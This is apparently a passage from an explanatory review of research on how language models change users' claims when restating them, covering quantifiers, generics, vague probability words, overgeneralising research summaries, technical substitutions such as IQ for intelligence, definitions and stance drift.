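Longer reasoning often makes models take "some" more literally. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, gave models sentences such as "Some boys play" and asked whether the speaker believes that not all boys play. They compared each model's answers when its reasoning was on and off, or set to high and low. In 30 of 40 open models, reasoning reduced at least one of two inferences, from "some" to "not all" or from "or" to "not both". The share of "not all" readings fell by 51 percentage points in Qwen3 32B and by 21 points in GPT-5.

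Kou and colleagues also interrupted a smaller model, Qwen3 8B, at various points in its reasoning and made it answer. With no reasoning, it chose "not all" 36 percent of the time. This rose to 52 percent after 128 tokens and fell to 1 percent by the end of the reasoning. In about two thirds of the chains of thought, the model gave the everyday reading at some early point but ended with the literal one.

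The effect isn't universal. Reasoning made DeepSeek-V4 more likely to infer "not all". It did the same for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the answer was yes or no, but made that inference slightly less likely when the model chose from three options. Kou and colleagues used fixed choices because they couldn't score free replies reliably, so their results don't show how often reasoning changes a restatement in conversation. A model could conceivably begin its reasoning by restating "some of the tests failed" as "some but not all", and end by treating the claim as compatible with every test having failed.

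### Generalisations without a quantifier

"Dogs bark" is a generic, a generalisation with no quantifier. Generics tolerate exceptions, but no fixed proportion determines when they are true. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives examples that cover almost the whole range:

- "Squares have four sides" has no exceptions.
- "Birds fly" is true of a majority.
- "Ducks lay eggs" is true only of a restricted group, since drakes and ducklings don't.
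- "Pit bulls attack children" describes something striking that very few of the dogs do.

A percentage can't explain why people accept some bare generalisations and reject others. People accept "Ducks lay eggs" but not "Ducks are female", even though at least as many ducks are female as lay eggs.

This makes restatements with generics hard to judge by the situation test. If 70 of the 100 jobs don't reward intelligence, "Most jobs don't reward intelligence" is true. Some readers would also accept "Jobs don't reward intelligence" as a fair generalisation, while others would object that 30 jobs do. The restatement may be harmless if the model then treats it loosely, but not if the model cites a few exceptions to refute it.

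The reply about IQ turned the user's "most jobs don't reward it, and some punish it" into a claim about jobs in general.

Suppose that 70 of the 100 jobs don't reward intelligence and that 10 of those 70 punish it. The user is then right that most jobs don't reward intelligence and that some punish it. A model that cites surgery, law and software engineering as fields that reward intelligence has found three exceptions, but it would need at least 50 to refute "most". To refute "some punish it", the model would have to show that no job does.

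The evidence in the reply, "studies show it does", is a generic too. If 40 of the 100 jobs reward intelligence well and the other 60 don't reward it at all, a study that averages over all 100 could still find a positive effect, even though most of the jobs don't reward intelligence.

### Quantifiers combined with "not"

"Most jobs don't reward intelligence" sounds much like "It's not true that most jobs reward intelligence". If "most" means more than half, the two claims differ only when exactly half of jobs reward intelligence. Neither group is then a majority, so the first claim is false and the second is true.

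The gap is much wider for a speaker who uses "most" only for large majorities. This table shows how many of the 100 jobs must fail to reward intelligence for each claim to be true:

| Claim | If "most" starts at 51 | If "most" starts at 70 |
|---|---|---|
| "Most jobs don't reward it" | 51 or more | 70 or more |
| "It's not true that most jobs reward it" | 50 or more | 31 or more |

Suppose 40 out of 80 jobs reward intelligence, and a speaker says it is not true that most jobs do. The speaker is right, because half is not most. If the model restates this as "You say most jobs don't reward intelligence", it moves the "not" and turns a true claim into a false one.

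An English sentence that puts "all" before a negation can be ambiguous. "All the jobs don't reward intelligence" can mean that none of them do, or only that not all of them do. "All that glitters is not gold" has the weaker meaning, that not everything that glitters is gold. One job that rewards intelligence is enough to refute the stronger reading, but the weaker reading is true as long as at least one job doesn't reward it. "Not all jobs reward intelligence" is clearer because it has only the weaker reading.

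### Where people draw the line

A model can't match everyone's use of "most", because people don't fully agree on it. *Are Semantic Representations Stable?* (Sarafoglou, Giacobello and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 63 people read a sentence with invented words, such as "Most of the gleerbs are fizzda". The participants then read a percentage, such as "20% of the gleerbs are fizzda", and judged whether the first sentence was true. The invented words kept knowledge of real things from influencing the answers.

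The researchers estimated that people start to accept both "most" and "more than half" at about 50 percent. Above that point, people soon accepted "more than half" but were less certain about "most". Earlier studies that Sarafoglou and colleagues review also found that answers about "most" were slower and less consistent near the threshold, and differed more between people. So "more than half" isn't always a safe restatement of "most", even though the textbook definition treats them as equivalent.

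The participants repeated the task about two weeks later. A statistical model that let people's use of quantifiers change fitted the data far better than one that held it fixed, but the changes were small. The average threshold for "most" rose from 50 to 51 percent, and people with a high threshold in the first session tended to have a high one in the second.

Montero and colleagues tested how people and models choose a quantifier. They showed 240 speakers of six languages pictures of 100 black squares and white circles. Participants completed the sentence "... objects are squares" with "most", "many", "some" or "a few", or the equivalents in their language, and estimated the percentage of squares. Five models did the same task.

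People used "most" more often for 91 to 100 percent than for any other range, partly because "all" and "nearly all" weren't among the choices. The models had the same choices, but the two reasoning models, o4-mini and GLM-4.6V, used "most" most frequently somewhere between 51 and 70 percent. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, used it for nearly every percentage, including many below half.

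The two reasoning models generally put the quantifiers in a sensible order, though GLM-4.6V rarely used "many". They differed from people mainly in the amounts they attached to the words. If they interpret "most" the way they use it, they may read a user's "most" as a slim majority when the user means "nearly all", which would weaken the claim. The experiment didn't test this, and the models are no longer current. Larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones on FRoG (2024), a benchmark of arithmetic problems containing vague quantifiers, but it is now mainly of historical interest.

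### Turning vague words into numbers

Vague words for frequency and risk cause similar problems, especially in medicine. Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, reviewed 24 studies in which people put numbers on such words. People took "rare" to mean 10 percent on average, though individual answers varied widely. But under the European Commission's guidance for drug labels, a "rare" side effect affects at most 1 person in 1,000, according to Vanderbilt Health.

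Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, a study in *JAMA Network Open*, examined which meaning chatbots use. In March 2025 they put patients' questions about ten such words to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Left to themselves, the chatbots often gave no number. ChatGPT-4o avoided one in 94 percent of its replies, and Claude in 31 percent. The researchers then instructed them to give a single probability. The table shows some of the results, in percent:

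| Word | European guidance | People's average | Chatbots' average | Lowest and highest chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01–0.1 | 10.0 | 4.2 | 1.6, 6.0 |
| Uncommon | 0.1–1 | 17.6 | 11.8 | 9.5, 15.0 |
| Common | 1–10 | 58.7 | 36.2 | 16.5, 65.5 |
| Usual | none | 75.4 | 42.0 | 15.1, 52.5 |
| Very likely | none | 84.3 | 82.2 | 77.0, 90.0 |

The chatbots were generally closer to ordinary usage than to the guidance, but they disagreed with each other, with figures for "common" ranging from 16.5 percent for Claude to 65.5 percent for Gemini. For 33 of the 40 combinations of chatbot and word, the answer changed significantly when the question sounded anxious or the condition was more serious.

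Suppose a user reads on a drug's label that a side effect is rare and repeats this to a chatbot. If the chatbot restates "rare" as "about 4 percent", it gives a risk at least 40 times higher than the label does. It might then warn the user against underestimating a risk that the user had described correctly. A chatbot that repeated the word "rare", or asked where it came from, would avoid this mistake. Because Jackson and colleagues asked directly for numbers, their results don't show how often chatbots replace such words with numbers unprompted.

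*Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (Tabach, 2026) used a different kind of test, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to act on ten intensity words, from "slightly" to "drastically". The model received an instruction such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation" and had to set the percentage of time. Tabach ran each prompt 30 times and changed only the intensity word between prompts.

The ten words produced only five different median values. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all led to 50 percent, while "drastically" and "dramatically" led to 70. "Moderately" led to 45, lower than "slightly". These runs didn't give the model the current percentage, so 50 percent could have been slightly more or vastly more.

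When Tabach did supply the current percentage, it usually mattered more than the word. Starting from 5 percent or less, strong words led to results about 40 points higher than weak ones did. Starting from 75 percent, all ten words led to 80 percent. At 89 percent, the model made no change in 121 of 300 runs. Strangely, the weaker words always led to a change, while several of the stronger ones never did.

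The test covered one small model and one kind of task, and Tabach ranked the words without checking the ranking against people's judgements. It also measured actions, and a model might repeat "slightly" faithfully in a sentence even if it can't turn the word into a sensible number. But if the model puts a number in its restatement, a user who wants "slightly" higher spending on parks could face objections to a budget they never proposed.

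### Summaries that drop the limits

The largest body of evidence on quantifiers in rewriting comes from summaries of research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries by ten models. Most were summaries of 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and 600 were of full medical articles. The researchers checked whether each text contained a "generalised" conclusion, which they defined as any of three things:

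- a generic, such as "parental warmth is protective", where a narrower claim would name a number or a specific group;
- a result in the present tense, which reaches beyond the people studied;
- a recommendation to act.

One study found that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary left out the placebo comparison, the doses and the 26-week period, and described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

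Across all the models, the odds that a summary contained a generalised conclusion were about double the odds for the original abstracts. Among the models tested for how often they replaced one type of conclusion with another, the most frequent broadening was from a quantified claim to a generic. The models differed greatly in how often they added a generalised conclusion to an abstract that had none. These are the results for 100 medical abstracts, first with a plain request for a summary and then with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies:

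| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

Telling these models to avoid inaccuracies made most of them worse, and DeepSeek much worse. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76 percent. None of the Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts, but this doesn't prove they were faithful, given Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 22 percent.

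People overgeneralise too, so Peters and Chin-Yee compared models with specialists who had summarised the same 100 medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The specialists' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the specialists' (95 percent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The comparison covered only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. The specialists also set a high standard, and press officers might have overgeneralised more.

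These figures don't directly measure how often a chat model distorts a user's opinion. The researchers counted even a change from "was associated" to "is associated", which many readers would barely notice. A summary also has to leave something out, whereas a model restating one sentence can easily keep "most". Still, the tasks are similar, because in both the model has to put someone else's limited claim into its own words, and it often drops the limits.

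Nobody appears to have repeated the study on newer models. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 200 clinical trials. The main fault in all three models' summaries was claims that the source didn't support, but that category is broader than overgeneralisation, so the result doesn't show whether newer models keep quantifiers better.

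In a follow-up study, *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 how widely they thought scientific findings applied. Participants and models rated conclusions such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". For generics like this one, psychologists' ratings were 0.32 points narrower than laypeople's, and biomedical researchers' were 0.48 points narrower. ChatGPT-5's ratings were 0.25 points broader than laypeople's, and DeepSeek's were 0.53 points broader.

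The participants also chose the best wording for a typical research finding. Only 6 percent picked the bare generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment", and 64 percent preferred "This study suggests that ...". ChatGPT-5 picked the generic 52 percent of the time, while DeepSeek mostly made the same choice as the human majority. A tendency to choose plain assertions could also lead a model to drop "may" and "could" when it rewrites a claim.

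Peters and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may reflect both how broad a sentence sounds and how widely the rater believes the finding applies. They also report earlier work in which models confused generics with claims about every member of a group. Both points suggest that a model may misread users who generalise loosely. Someone who writes "Landlords overcharge" after three bad tenancies may mean that it happens often, but a model that takes this as a claim about all landlords can refute it with one counterexample.

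## Technical wording: when a formal measure replaces the user's word

A restatement can keep every "not" and "most" in a user's claim and still change its subject by substituting technical terms, as the reply about IQ did. Psychologists have plenty of data on IQ and job performance, but what the user's own words describe is harder to measure.

No published study appears to measure how often chat models replace a user's word with a formal measure when they respond to opinions. The closest evidence comes from other tasks, such as data analysis, logic problems and questions about contracts.

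### From a word to a measure

Nobody can observe intelligence directly, so researchers use something measurable in its place, such as a test score. Choosing that stand-in is called operationalisation. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) gives the usual terms from the social sciences: the concept is a "construct", and its observable stand-ins are "indicators". A measurement model describes how they relate. A simple one, with two indicators *x₁* and *x₂* of a construct *C*, looks like this:

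*x₁* = *λ₁C* + *ε₁*

*x₂* = *λ₂C* + *ε₂*

Each *λ* measures how strongly the indicator responds to the construct. Each *ε* is error, meaning everything else that affects the score, such as tiredness or practice on similar questions.

A test has construct validity if it measures the intended construct, according to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025). Consistent results are not enough, because a bathroom scale can give the same reading every morning and still be a poor measure of fitness.

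An IQ test sets tasks such as defining words, continuing number series and completing patterns, then compares a person's result with those of other people of the same age. The average score is 100, and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) says IQ scores played a crucial role in the history of psychology, but questions whether they suit AI systems. A model trained on material from the test could outscore a model with better abilities elsewhere.

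In everyday speech, "intelligence" also covers things like reading a stranger well, asking a good question in a meeting or knowing when to drop an argument. Some researchers doubt that intelligence forms a single scale. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) mentions the view that there are different kinds of cognition, with no ranking among them. A user who holds that view can't express it as a claim about one score.

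### IQ scores and job performance

The model in the example was right that studies link IQ scores to job performance. These studies usually report a correlation, which is 0 if higher scores don't go with better performance and 1 if the two rise together perfectly.

*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) combines 153 samples from this century's studies, totaling 40,740 people. The average correlation was 0.16, or 0.22 after statistical corrections. The best-known older figure, from Schmidt and Hunter in 1998, was 0.51. In 2022, Sackett and colleagues reduced the estimate for twentieth-century data to 0.31.

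To make these figures easier to compare, the last column below shows how often the higher scorer of two randomly chosen workers would be the better performer, assuming that both scores and performance follow a bell curve. A coin toss would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Estimate | Correlation | Higher scorer performs better |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | 0.51 | 67% |
| Sackett and colleagues, 2022 | 0.31 | 60% |
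| This century's studies, corrected | 0.22 | 57% |
| This century's studies, uncorrected | 0.16 | 55% |

Much of the dispute is about the corrections. One allows for inconsistent performance ratings, which hide part of any real relationship. The more controversial one allows for range restriction. If an employer hires only high scorers, their scores will be too similar to predict much, so researchers adjust the correlation upwards to estimate what it would be among all applicants. According to *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?*, such corrections raised the correlations in older studies from between 0.2 and 0.3 to about 0.5.

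Critics of the higher figures argue that the adjustment was too large for studies of existing employees, few of whom got their jobs through the test in question. Defenders reply that hiring, promotion and dismissal narrow the range of scores among existing employees too, and the argument continues. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) supports the continued use of such tests in hiring and admissions.

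Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability Validity*, analysed 649 correlations from four periods and found that the relationship between mental ability test scores and job performance has itself weakened. At the extremes, test scores accounted for 42.3 percent of the variation in performance in the older, corrected data, but only 2.6 percent in recent data. They attribute this to education, which now filters people before they apply and so makes the applicants for any one job more alike.

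A model can correctly write that IQ scores predict job performance, though it should add that the effect is modest and disputed. But the user's claim was about what jobs reward. In studies of this effect, performance usually means a supervisor's rating, and a good rating doesn't guarantee better pay or a promotion. To test the user's claim, a researcher would have to compare the pay and promotion of more and less intelligent people within each job, then count the jobs in which the more intelligent people were paid more or promoted more often.

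Low correlations wouldn't prove the user right either. Steel and Fariborzi argue that employers use degrees as a stand-in for mental ability. An employer might therefore reward intelligence when hiring, even if test scores only weakly predict who performs best afterwards.

The difference between IQ and intelligence adds further uncertainty. Suppose that IQ scores have a correlation of *a* = 0.7 with intelligence in the user's sense. This is an invented figure, but a respectable one for an indicator. Let *b* = 0.22 be the correlation between IQ scores and performance. Without further assumptions, the correlation between intelligence and performance could be anywhere in the range

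*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

which runs from −0.54 to 0.85. The simple measurement model gives a much more definite answer. If the error in the IQ scores is unrelated to performance, the correlation is *b*/*a*, or about 0.31. But this assumption fails if the test misses a part of intelligence that matters at work, such as skill with people. A user who says "intelligence" and not "IQ" may have that very part in mind.

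### Happiness, poverty and unemployment

Many other everyday words have official statistics that a model could substitute for them. These are constructed examples:

| What the user wrote | Technical restatement | Situation where only the user's claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| "People here are less happy than they were" | "Average life satisfaction has fallen" | Daily moods are worse, but people still rate their lives 7 out of 10 |
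| "Poverty is getting worse in my town" | "More households are below the poverty line" | The number is the same, but those households have less to live on |
| "Lots of people round here have no work" | "The local unemployment rate is high" | Many have stopped looking for work, so the rate leaves them out |

Measured poverty can even fall while hardship increases. A common European measure counts a household as poor if its income is below 60 percent of the national median. Suppose the median is €30,000, so the poverty line is €18,000, and a family lives on €17,500. In a recession, the median falls to €28,000, the line to €16,800 and the family's income to €17,000. The family is worse off but no longer counts as poor. If many families are in this position, a model could cite accurate figures to tell a user that poverty has fallen, even though hardship has increased.

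If the line had stayed at €18,000, the same family would still count as poor, so the choice of measure can determine who wins the argument. *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts* (2026) discusses how historians turn contested concepts into measurable proxies. It calls this translation "never neutral" and warns that results depend on the proxy historians start with.

The closest evidence that models make such choices silently comes from data analysis. *ConDABench* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks for "the growth rate". A human analyst would probably ask whether the user means revenue or customers, and over what period. A language model tends to pick one interpretation, perhaps last year's revenue growth, and calculate it without mentioning the alternatives.

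*Exploring the Semantic Gap in Agentic Data Systems* (2026) describes similar failures in systems that write and run their own database queries. The queries were valid and ran properly, but they didn't measure the concept the user had asked about. Human analysts know how their organisation defines its terms, while these systems often have only the database and a little documentation. A chat model has a similar lack of context when a stranger uses the word "intelligence".

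### Technical terms read in their everyday sense

Models can also make the opposite mistake and read a technical term in its everyday sense. In statistics, a "significant" difference is one that would be unlikely to arise by chance if there were no real difference. Suppose a user writes that two drugs "didn't differ significantly" in a small trial, and the model objects that a gap of ten percentage points would matter a great deal to patients. The model has read "significantly" as "importantly", but the user was talking about chance, so both claims could be true.

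The everyday meaning of "conversational" may have misled every model that Ejaz, Peña and Herbold tested in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026). They took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a subtly false version of each by deleting a phrase or substituting words. The standard defines "conversational" as describing a system whose interaction with its user resembles a human dialogue. All the models accepted a false version that left out the user and the system, and so would also cover two machines exchanging messages. Ejaz and colleagues point out that the false version still sounds plausible because people ordinarily think of a conversation as something between humans.

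The models caught most of the other false definitions, but they also rejected many correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 75 percent of the correct definitions. The other models, including GPT-5.2 with and without reasoning, accepted between 16 and 38 percent. The prompt shown in the study has a space for the definition but none for the term, which may have made correct definitions harder to recognise. Even so, a model could dispute a technical term that a user has used correctly.

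Some models also corrected a false definition while restating it. "Standby redundancy" means keeping spare components inactive until a failure occurs "in a primary element", and the false version omitted those last four words. GPT-5.2, with reasoning on, accepted the false version but explained that the spare takes over when the primary element fails. This explanation is more accurate than the definition it restates but isn't faithful to it, so a user who had forgotten the condition wouldn't learn of the mistake from such a reply.

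Asking for simple language can make a model leave out a word's other meanings. Ellinger, Anschütz and Groh (2025), in *Simplifications are Absolutists*, asked five models, all now old, to define words with several meanings. They counted a reply as complete if it gave every meaning or made clear that there were others. GPT-4o mini's replies were complete 78 percent of the time with a plain request, 22 percent with a request for simple language and 1 percent with a request for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old. Its simplified definition of "bat" mentioned only the animal. Reminding models that some words have more than one meaning generally helped, especially when the prompt asked for simpler language.

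### Definitions stated in the prompt

A local definition is a special meaning that a speaker or document gives a familiar word. A model may read the definition and still go back to the usual meaning. Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) call this "semantic override" in *When Models Ignore Definitions*.

They gave 30 short problems in logic and circuit design to Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. In the notation of one problem, *A* + *B* means "*A* or *B*", *A*′ means "not *A*", and *AB* normally means "*A* and *B*". The problem redefined *AB* to mean *A* + *B*, then asked the models to simplify *AB* + *A*′*B*. The two readings lead to different answers:

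- With the new definition, the expression becomes (*A* + *B*) + (*A*′ + *B*). This is always true, because either *A* or *A*′ must be.
- With the usual definition, it means "*A* and *B*, or not-*A* and *B*", which simplifies to *B*.

ChatGPT and Gemini answered *B*. Claude followed the new definition here, but in another problem it rejected a redefinition of a standard circuit component and used the textbook definition.

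Claude and ChatGPT each got 90 percent of the problems right, and Gemini got 80 percent. Thota and colleagues conclude that all three models did worst on redefinitions and that semantic override was the most common error. Their own tables don't support either conclusion. Each model did equally badly or worse on some other kind of problem:

| Model | Correct on redefinitions | Correct on its worst other category |
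|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.7% | 85.7% (missing information) |
| ChatGPT-5.2 Pro | 85.7% | 83.3% (ambiguous hardware terms) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.4% | 71.4% (missing information) |

The error counts don't agree either. The overall scores imply 12 wrong answers, but the detailed list of failures contains 14, not counting a few answers marked as partly correct. Only three of the 14 are semantic overrides. In seven, the model filled in missing information without saying so. For example, all three models assumed that a reset signal of 1 clears a memory circuit, although some circuits clear when the signal is 0.

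The study included only seven redefinition problems, and one answer changes a model's score on them by 14 percentage points, so it shows that semantic override can happen in capable models but not how often. The unstated assumptions are closer to the IQ swap, because in both cases the model picks one possible meaning and doesn't mention the others.

A much larger test suggests that the best models nearly always follow a definition given in the prompt. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, November 2026) used 1,244 questions in which the prompt gives a word a new meaning. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning in 99.8 percent of them and GPT-5.6 Terra in 95.0 percent, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in only 63.0 percent.

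### Definitions missing from the prompt

The rest of Wu and Xiao's study examines what happens when a model hasn't been given a document's own definition of a word. One of their contracts defines "Trademarks" as only the names listed in an attached exhibit, and another clause requires a distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. GPT-5.6 Terra was asked whether the distributor must report misuse of a similar name that isn't on the list. It answered incorrectly when it was given only the reporting clause, and correctly when it was also given the definition.

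A model can easily answer without seeing a term's definition, because systems that answer questions about long documents often give the model only a few passages. In Wu and Xiao's contract tests, those passages included the relevant definition only 29 to 44 percent of the time.

For their most controlled test, they invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Some of the terms were common words with new meanings, some were made-up words, and some were common words in their usual sense. Two models answered 456 multiple-choice questions without seeing the definitions. These are their error rates:

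| Kind of word | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 36.5% | 44.2% |
| Made-up word | 12.7% | 25.3% |
| Common word in its usual sense | 4.2% | 14.8% |

The results fit the idea that models fall back on a familiar meaning. Made-up words did not cause the most errors, which suggests that unfamiliarity was not the main problem. A made-up word looks as if it needs explaining, whereas nothing about "Trademarks" or "intelligence" suggests that the speaker means something unusual.

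The models' confidence was a poor predictor of these errors. Wu and Xiao measured this with AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks less certain than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is chance. On common words with new meanings, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 0.46 based on its stated confidence and 0.56 based on how much its answers varied when the researchers repeated the question.

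Asking repeatedly didn't help much either. DeepSeek V4 Flash initially got 229 of 761 questions wrong. On 93 of those 229, it gave the same wrong answer ten more times, and on 142, the majority vote among the ten new answers was still wrong. A second model may not catch the mistake, since DeepSeek also missed 78 percent of the questions GPT-6 Astra got wrong. If the two models' errors had been unrelated, that figure would have been about 29 percent.

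Wu and Xiao then gave DeepSeek V4 Flash one of three kinds of help: the original definition, a short explanation that a model wrote from the source, or an explanation of the term that DeepSeek wrote itself without seeing the source. Some questions shared words with the definitions, which could have given the answer away, so the last column covers only the questions that passed a check for this.

| Help given | Correct, all 761 questions | Correct, 180 questions without shared wording |
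|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 61.7% |
| Original definition | 96.6% | 91.1% |
| Explanation written from the source | 94.9% | 88.3% |
| The model's own explanation | 70.8% | 54.4% |

The model's own explanation fixed 86 answers but spoiled 79 others, probably because the model had only its general knowledge of the word to draw on. The meaning of a word in a user's opinion comes from the user. A model that defines "intelligence" on its own is likely to produce the usual meaning again, so it would do better to ask the user or look for clues earlier in the conversation.

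Definitions helped less in real contracts. On 1,500 questions, the contract's definition raised GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy from 78.7 to 84.0 percent. It corrected 163 answers, about half of the original errors, but made 83 correct answers wrong. Some definitions refer to other parts of the contract, which the model couldn't see, and the sample deliberately included a large share of difficult questions. On a separate set of 671 contract questions, the original wording raised accuracy from 77.2 to 98.2 percent, so the smaller gain doesn't apply to contracts in general.

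Flawed questions may have caused some of the remaining errors. Models wrote most of the questions, along with their answer keys. When one of the researchers checked 27 questions against the sources, 14 were invalid or had too little support for the official answer. That sample favoured questions on which two checking models had disagreed, so the proportion for the whole set is probably lower. But six of the nine contract questions in the sample had such problems, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on the contract figures.

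Wu and Xiao also found that a small model could predict which of the invented-vocabulary questions DeepSeek V4 Flash would get wrong, with an AUROC of 0.85. The small model needed the correct answers to do this, so the method can help people design tests but can't warn a user during a conversation. The study doesn't cover what models do when they can ask for clarification, or how often missing definitions cause trouble in ordinary use.

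### When a precise restatement is fair

Replacing a vague word with a measurable one can improve a discussion. "Most jobs don't reward intelligence" is hard to test because a user who never defines "intelligence" can dismiss any contrary evidence as being about something else. A definite measure makes the claim testable. It may also be what the user meant, since some people use "intelligence" to mean IQ.

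*On Ambiguity* (2026) sets out a method for this, which is to list an ambiguous term's possible meanings as separate, precise terms, then ask how the discussion changes if one of them replaces the original. If "intelligence" could mean test scores, good judgement or skill with people, and "reward" could mean pay or promotion, a user's claim that contains both words has six versions. Some may be true and others false, and the user may not have noticed the difference. *On Ambiguity* also accepts that a flexible term may do no harm if the context settles its meaning or the possible meanings are close together.

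Formal measures can also correct for personal bias. *On the usefulness of testing intelligence* (2025) argues that relying entirely on non-standardised methods in schools and clinics would make decisions more subjective and more prone to error. But it defends intelligence tests only when people interpret them carefully and combine them with other information, which a chat model doesn't do when it rebuts a user's claim with one line about IQ.

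In 1950, Alan Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" too vague and openly replaced it with the question of whether a machine could pass for a person in a written conversation. Readers could see the change and object to it, and many have. Models can preserve such an announcement when they rewrite it. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) includes several rewordings of Turing's passage by language models, and they keep the statement that one question is replacing another.

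A chat model can fairly replace a user's word with a formal measure if it says it is doing so, explains why and lets the user reject the change. In the intelligence example, it might write: "Most of the research uses IQ scores, so I'll start there, though you may mean something broader. IQ scores modestly predict job performance, but that doesn't show whether employers reward it." This reply presents the same evidence as one that begins "You claim IQ doesn't predict job performance", but it doesn't attribute the technical claim to the user.

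The justification should explain why the measure bears on this particular claim. It isn't enough to say that IQ is easy to measure, because height is too. If the user rejects the measure and says they meant good judgement, the model can still mention the IQ studies as background, but it can no longer count them as an objection.

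## Why a claim changes while it is being reworded

To restate a claim, a model has to read it, choose which parts to keep and write the new version. Suppose a user writes "The bus is often late on Sundays" and the model replies "You say the bus is always late." The model may have misread "often" as "nearly always". It may have read the sentence correctly and then left out "on Sundays" as a minor detail. Or it may have written "always" by mistake because "always late" is a common phrase.

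These steps describe the task, not separate parts of the program, but asking the model a question can help tell them apart. If someone asks which days the user complained about and the model answers "Sundays", it read that part correctly and the error came in a later step.

A model that can detect altered negations may still reverse a claim's meaning when it rewords the claim. *VWEN* (2026) describes small models that paraphrase Vietnamese. One of them caught every negation that the researchers had deliberately altered, but when it paraphrased a question about the body retaining water, it reversed the meaning.

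### Changes in stance

Liu and colleagues studied stance drift by having each model write an argument and then read it. They took 112 propositions from a set of debate topics, such as "We should increase fuel tax". They gave the model one of five stances, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and told it to argue for that stance in at most 100 words without naming it. A second call to the same model, with no access to the first, then read the argument and chose the stance it expressed. They ran this 100 times for each stance on each proposition. By default, no model kept a stated position more than 70 percent of the time.

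For a given proposition, let *Tᵢⱼ* be the share of trials starting from stance *i* that ended at stance *j*. The stance preservation rate (SPR) averages the cases in which the two match:

SPR = average over all propositions of (*T₁₁* + *T₂₂* + *T₃₃* + *T₄₄* + *T₅₅*) / 5

A perfect model would score 1, and random guessing would score 0.2. GPT-5.4, the newest of the nine models, scored 0.593. The table shows how it did on each stance, along with the results of a later run that added reflection and reasoning:

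| Starting stance | Share kept by default | Main change by default | Share kept with reflection and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 99.6% | almost none | 96.1% |
| Agree | 14.7% | 77.7% became "agree strongly" | 72.2% |
| Neutral | 70.3% | 29.7% took a side | 60.7% |
| Disagree | 13.6% | 86.3% became "disagree strongly" | 66.6% |
| Disagree strongly | 98.2% | 1.1% changed sides | 91.8% |

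By default, GPT-5.4 changed sides in only 1.8 percent of all trials. Its main error was failing to preserve the difference between moderate and strong opinions. A model whose only error was to make every moderate opinion strong would score exactly 0.6.

The other models scored between 0.438 (GPT-3.5) and 0.686 (GPT-4.1). For seven of the nine models, the most common error was making moderate views extreme. For GPT-3.5 and the small Gemma 3n E4B, it was reversing the stance, which happened in about 18 percent of trials. All nine made moderate views extreme more often than the reverse. If the models simply had trouble judging how strong a view was, they should make errors in both directions.

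The task may explain some of this. A 100-word argument has room for reasons but few reservations, and the model couldn't write "I agree, though not strongly". A person who had to argue for a fuel tax under the same rules might also sound like a firm supporter. The study had no human writers, so it can't rule this out.

Nine people each read 100 arguments that GPT-5.4 had written about the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned", 20 for each assigned stance. If most readers saw a different stance from the assigned one, the researchers counted a writing error. If GPT-5.4 then labelled the argument with a different stance from the one most readers saw, they counted a reading error. There were writing errors in 26 of the 100 arguments and reading errors in 53, and some arguments had both.

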